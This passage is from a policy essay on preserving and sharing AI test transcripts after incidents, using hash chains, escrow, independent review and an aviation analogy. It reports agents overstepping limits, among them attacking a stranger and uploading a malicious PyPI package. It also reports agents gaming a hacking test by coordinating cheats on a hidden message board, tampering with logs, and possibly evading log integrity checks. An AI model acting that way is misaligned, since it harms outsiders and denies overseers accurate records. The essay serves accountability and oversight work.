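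Someone at the institute can remove sensitive details such as officials' names, which a developer rarely needs to understand why a model attacked a stranger. Redaction removes more of the evidence a developer needs when the model was reasoning about the secret itself. In a classified test, the target and the task may both be secret, and the only useful solution may be for the developer to employ a few people with clearance.

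### When the institute made the mistake

In AISI's July test, some prompts wrongly prohibited the intended solution, and only AISI knew enough about the network to recognise the error. AISI also conceded that it had accepted the risks of open internet access for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement "quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

An institute in this position holds the evidence of its own mistakes. It could truthfully report everything the model did but omit the faulty instruction that made the behaviour more likely. The developer would have the prompt but couldn't tell that it was wrong.

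To its credit, AISI disclosed both problems within a week of the alert, despite some damage to its reputation. But the disclosure was AISI's choice, and another institute might choose differently.

A record made before the test would be a better safeguard. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm in advance that each challenge can be solved in principle, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task can't be completed. AISI has promised to run its own checks that tasks are correctly specified. If an institute kept dated results of these checks and gave them to the developer with the harness configuration, the developer could see whether the test had worked as intended.

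### Seven ways to share the evidence

The table compares the main options for a transcript that the institute holds. The timings are rough estimates.

| Option | What the developer learns | Who sees the transcript | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer after an incident | Everything in the log | Researchers the two sides agree on | Days | Secret test content leaves the institute's control |
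| Redacted transcripts | Most actions and reasoning | A wider group at the developer | Days to weeks | Replays start from text the model never read |
| Supervised viewing | Everything, but without keeping a copy | A few visitors to the institute | Days to weeks | Researchers can't use it with the model's weights |
| Delayed release | Everything, once the institute retires the challenge | Researchers the two sides agree on | Months | The developer may have replaced the model |
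| Retention by both sides | Nothing new | Nobody new | At once | Preserves the evidence without sharing it |
| Escrow with a third party | Nothing until an agreed event occurs | Nobody, then whoever the terms name | At once, then on release | The two sides may dispute whether the event occurred |
| Independent review | The reviewer's findings | The reviewer | Weeks to months | The reviewer sees only what each side provides |

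AISI and Anthropic combined the first two options after the July incident. Anthropic went further for one of its own incidents and published the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Outsiders can now check the company's account against the transcript and repeat parts of its analysis. But another developer could train on the transcript, perhaps by accident while collecting web text, so publication suits a challenge that its owner no longer needs.

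Supervised viewing is a compromise that would let a developer check quotations and look for obvious errors in the test. But researchers who want to study a model's activations need the weights and the transcript on the same computer, so either the transcript has to go to the developer or the weights to the institute. Most developers would much rather receive the transcript than hand over the weights, which are their most valuable asset.

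Delaying the release of transcripts protects the challenge, but models change quickly. With a six-month delay, Anthropic would not receive AISI's July transcripts until January 2027, and it had already released a newer version of the model, Mythos 5.1, by the start of September 2026.

Both sides should start by keeping their logs, whatever they decide later, because this costs little and reveals nothing. Escrow adds a copy that neither party controls. The institute would deposit an encrypted file with an organisation both sides trusted, which would release it under agreed conditions, such as an injury to an outsider or a court request. This protects against loss and secret editing. The organisation would need excellent security because a collection of successful attacks by frontier models would tempt hackers.

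### A hash chain with four entries

A single hash of a finished log can show that someone has changed the file, but not where. A hash chain can also locate the first change. The software computes each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash. The institute sends the hashes to the developer during the run but keeps the entries.

In this toy version, each log entry is a number. Each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the entry and dividing by 997. The chain starts from 7 and the first entry is 412, so the first hash is the remainder of 31 × 7 + 412 = 629, which is 629. The second entry is 385, so the second hash is the remainder of 31 × 629 + 385 = 19,884, which is 941.

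| Entry | What the agent did | Entry as a number | Hash sent to the developer | Hash if someone later changes entry 2 to 386 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened a login page | 412 | 629 | 629 |
| 2 | Guessed a password | 385 | 941 | 942 |
| 3 | Read a file | 290 | 548 | 579 |
| 4 | Submitted an answer | 156 | 195 | 159 |

Suppose the institute hands over the log a month later with entry 2 altered. The developer recomputes the chain and gets 942 where it had received 941. Every later hash is wrong too, but the first mismatch is at entry 2, so the developer knows the first change was there. Deleting an entry also changes the final hash, which would be 414 without entry 3.

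The institute can also prove one entry without revealing the others. If it discloses only entry 3, the developer computes 31 × 941 + 290 = 29,461, finds the remainder 548, and sees that it matches.

The toy rule isn't secure, because the developer could work backwards from two neighbouring hashes to the entry between them. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, which nobody knows how to reverse and which has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs instead of 997. It would also add a secret random number to each entry. Otherwise the developer could guess a short entry, such as a common command, and confirm the guess by hashing it.

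Like a single hash, a chain can't prove the log was true or complete in the first place. An institute could leave a whole run out of the chain, unless it registered every run with the developer at the start. If the developer never receives a hash marking the end of the chain, it can't tell whether someone removed the last entries.

The agent under test may itself tamper with the logs. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheating, partly by tampering with logs (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Sending each hash to another organisation immediately would expose an agent that rewrote old entries, but not one that had taken control of the logging software and was feeding it false entries.

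### What outside reviewers have been allowed to see

An independent reviewer can check things that can't be checked with hashes, such as whether an explanation fits the evidence. METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident is the most complete published example. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI did not have to let them in, and Platformer called its decision an "additional voluntary step".

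The known terms were mostly sensible. The reviewers state that they took no payment from OpenAI for the work, in a passage quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI could redact the report, and readers can't see what it removed. The reviewers did see it, and they say in their opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

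The review's main limit was the period it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, when many of the key steps took place. A company that sets the dates can exclude an earlier warning sign, whether or not it means to. Anthropic's own incidents show the risk, since the earliest known case happened six months before the others came to light.

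The reviewers also had little time. Axios reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. To read them all in six days, three people would each have had to read about 3,900 messages a day, so the reviewers can't have read them all on site. They would have had to rely on samples, searches or AI tools.

The reviewers still found a good deal. Greenblatt reported that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned board that week. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then organised a research effort lasting several days to get the cheats past the scorer. The reviewers' analysis was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own technical report.

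The two reports were not fully separate. OpenAI wrote that the reviewers' assessment had informed its own analysis, and that it had brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. This probably made OpenAI's report more accurate, but it also makes agreement between the two reports weaker confirmation than if neither team had seen the other's work.

METR has since also asked developers to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results.

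Anthropic's agreement with METR covers the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests. It is broader than OpenAI's because METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension. If the eight weeks started with the announcement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

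The agreement proved useful before METR reported anything. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, and a developer that has to give an outsider all its relevant records has a reason to locate them.

METR and Anthropic had worked together before. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, METR used an unredacted draft of an internal review and unredacted sample data from alignment tests of the Claude 4 models. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that the company's argument depended on, but it couldn't publish the answers. METR (2026) had similar access for its March review of the report on Opus 4.6. It read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In both reviews, readers had to trust METR's judgement of sensitive material they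 couldn't see.

For a state test, the reviewer needs both the institute and the developer to grant access. If either refused, the reviewer could check only half of the explanation.

### What the new testing rules cover

After the summer's incidents, developers and governments wrote new rules for dangerous tests. Most of the published rules are meant to stop an agent from causing harm, and they include little about who keeps the evidence if it does.

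Anthropic's August practices apply to every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. On their face they would cover AISI. Testers have to commit to four things:

- **Isolation.** By default, a cyber test runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API.
- **Checks beforehand.** Testers have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision, and they confirm that the challenge is solvable.
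- **Clear scope.** The prompt lists permitted targets and actions. It phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor follows the model's thinking, actions and network activity, and ends the exercise if the model goes out of scope.

The list has no rule on how long testers must keep transcripts, whether they should save a snapshot of the machine, or when Anthropic may see either. The agreements that individual testers sign may contain such rules. Live monitoring would at least make good records easier to keep, because a tester that already watches network traffic can save it. The requirement to monitor the model's thinking implies that testers receive the reasoning in some readable form, but if Anthropic supplies only a summary, the monitor will be judging that rather than the full reasoning.

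AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had made the three changes it promised in August: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. None of these changes commits AISI to keeping particular records or giving them to a developer. But they should help an investigator, because a live monitor can raise the alarm while the test machine still exists.

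Eleven days later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices that AISI considers most urgent for developers. AISI wants to develop them with industry, and they could later inform formal technical standards. Rules for keeping and handing over test records would fit naturally into such standards. But AISI stressed that it was not seeking to impose requirements, so developers could decline to follow those rules.

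*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian guidance published on 12 November for organisations that test AI for cyber work, covers monitoring and incident planning. It advises testers to practise emergency shutdowns and make sure operators can isolate a system. Isolating a machine, unlike shutting it down, preserves its memory for an investigator.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of independent testing organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, on the access, independence and transparency that outside evaluations need. Those conditions mainly protect evaluators from developers, and probably don't settle what an evaluator owes a developer after something goes wrong.

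*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in UK AI regulation, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, of independent checks on safety claims and of mandatory incident reporting. None of the ten headings concerns who keeps test records, but a law that filled those three gaps would be an obvious place to address it.

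### How air-accident investigators share evidence

Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict for decades. After a crash, the manufacturer knows the aircraft best and may also be to blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, gives control of the investigation to the state where the accident happened. That state's investigators take custody of the flight recorders. The countries that designed and built the aircraft may appoint representatives, who can bring the manufacturer's engineers as advisers.

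These representatives can examine the wreckage, take part in reading the recorders and receive copies of relevant documents. In return, they must share what they know and may not disclose the investigation's progress without permission. They can comment on the draft report, normally within 60 days. The investigating state can amend the report or attach the comments, and no one else can veto the report.

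Investigators can also punish a participant that breaks the rules. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 during Alaska Airlines flight 1282. That June, Boeing staff gave reporters unreleased details of the investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board let Boeing remain a party to the inquiry but cut off its access to the investigative information the board produced. An AI institute could adopt the same penalty for a developer that leaked or misused a transcript.

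Some evidence from the same accident was lost because nobody preserved it in time. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off after the landing, so it recorded over the emergency. Boeing kept security video from its factory for 30 days, so it no longer had footage of the work on the panel months earlier. Later in 2024, the US Congress passed a law requiring recorders that keep 25 hours. AI testing has no equivalent minimum for what a harness must record or how long anyone must keep the records.

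The comparison has an important flaw, because an air-accident investigator doesn't also run the airline. AISI designed and ran the July test, held its records and then investigated it. Giving an institute an accident investigator's powers would therefore strengthen its control over evidence about its own mistakes. Aviation's rules for handling evidence would transfer well to AI testing, but after an incident in a state test, someone from outside the institute should be in charge.

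### Clauses for a workable agreement

The existing memoranda are mostly non-binding, so these terms belong in a contract that both sides sign before a test. The time limits are suggestions. A contract couldn't override an export order, a criminal inquiry or the law on classified information, but it could require each side to tell the other when one of these prevented it from sharing.

| Clause | What it would require | Dispute it would settle |
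|---|---|---|
| Recording | The harness saves full outputs and network traffic, and the institute takes a snapshot before deleting a machine after a suspicious run | Whether a gap in the log hides something important |
| Run register | The institute registers each run at the start and sends the developer hashes until it ends | Whether anyone altered the log or left out a run |
| Notice | Each side tells the other within 24 hours of suspecting an incident | When the developer learned of it, and so when its reporting deadlines began |
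| Preservation | On notice, both sides suspend deletion, including of request records and raw reasoning | Whether either side let evidence expire |
| Model access | The developer keeps the exact model version available to investigators for a year | Whether the failure was a fluke or happens repeatedly |
| Handover | Within 14 days, the institute gives named researchers the failed runs, some normal runs, the configuration and its checks on the test | Whether the model or the test was at fault |
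| Reasoning | The developer gives the institute the raw reasoning for the same runs | What the model wrote where the institute has only a summary |
| Redaction | Whoever removes text marks the place and gives a reason, and a reviewer can see the original | Whether a redaction protects a secret or an embarrassment |
| Use | The developer keeps the files away from training staff and systems, and deletes them on an agreed date | Whether a later model's good score comes from having seen the test |
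| Publication | Each side has 14 days to comment on the other's draft, and the author publishes the comments but keeps the final decision | Who controls the findings |
| Independent review | Either side can call in an agreed reviewer, who sees both sides' records and chooses the period to examine | Who investigates when the institute or the developer may have caused the failure |
| Breach and ending | A side that misuses evidence loses access to more of it, and the duties to preserve records and keep secrets continue after the agreement ends | Whether either side can escape its duties by walking away |
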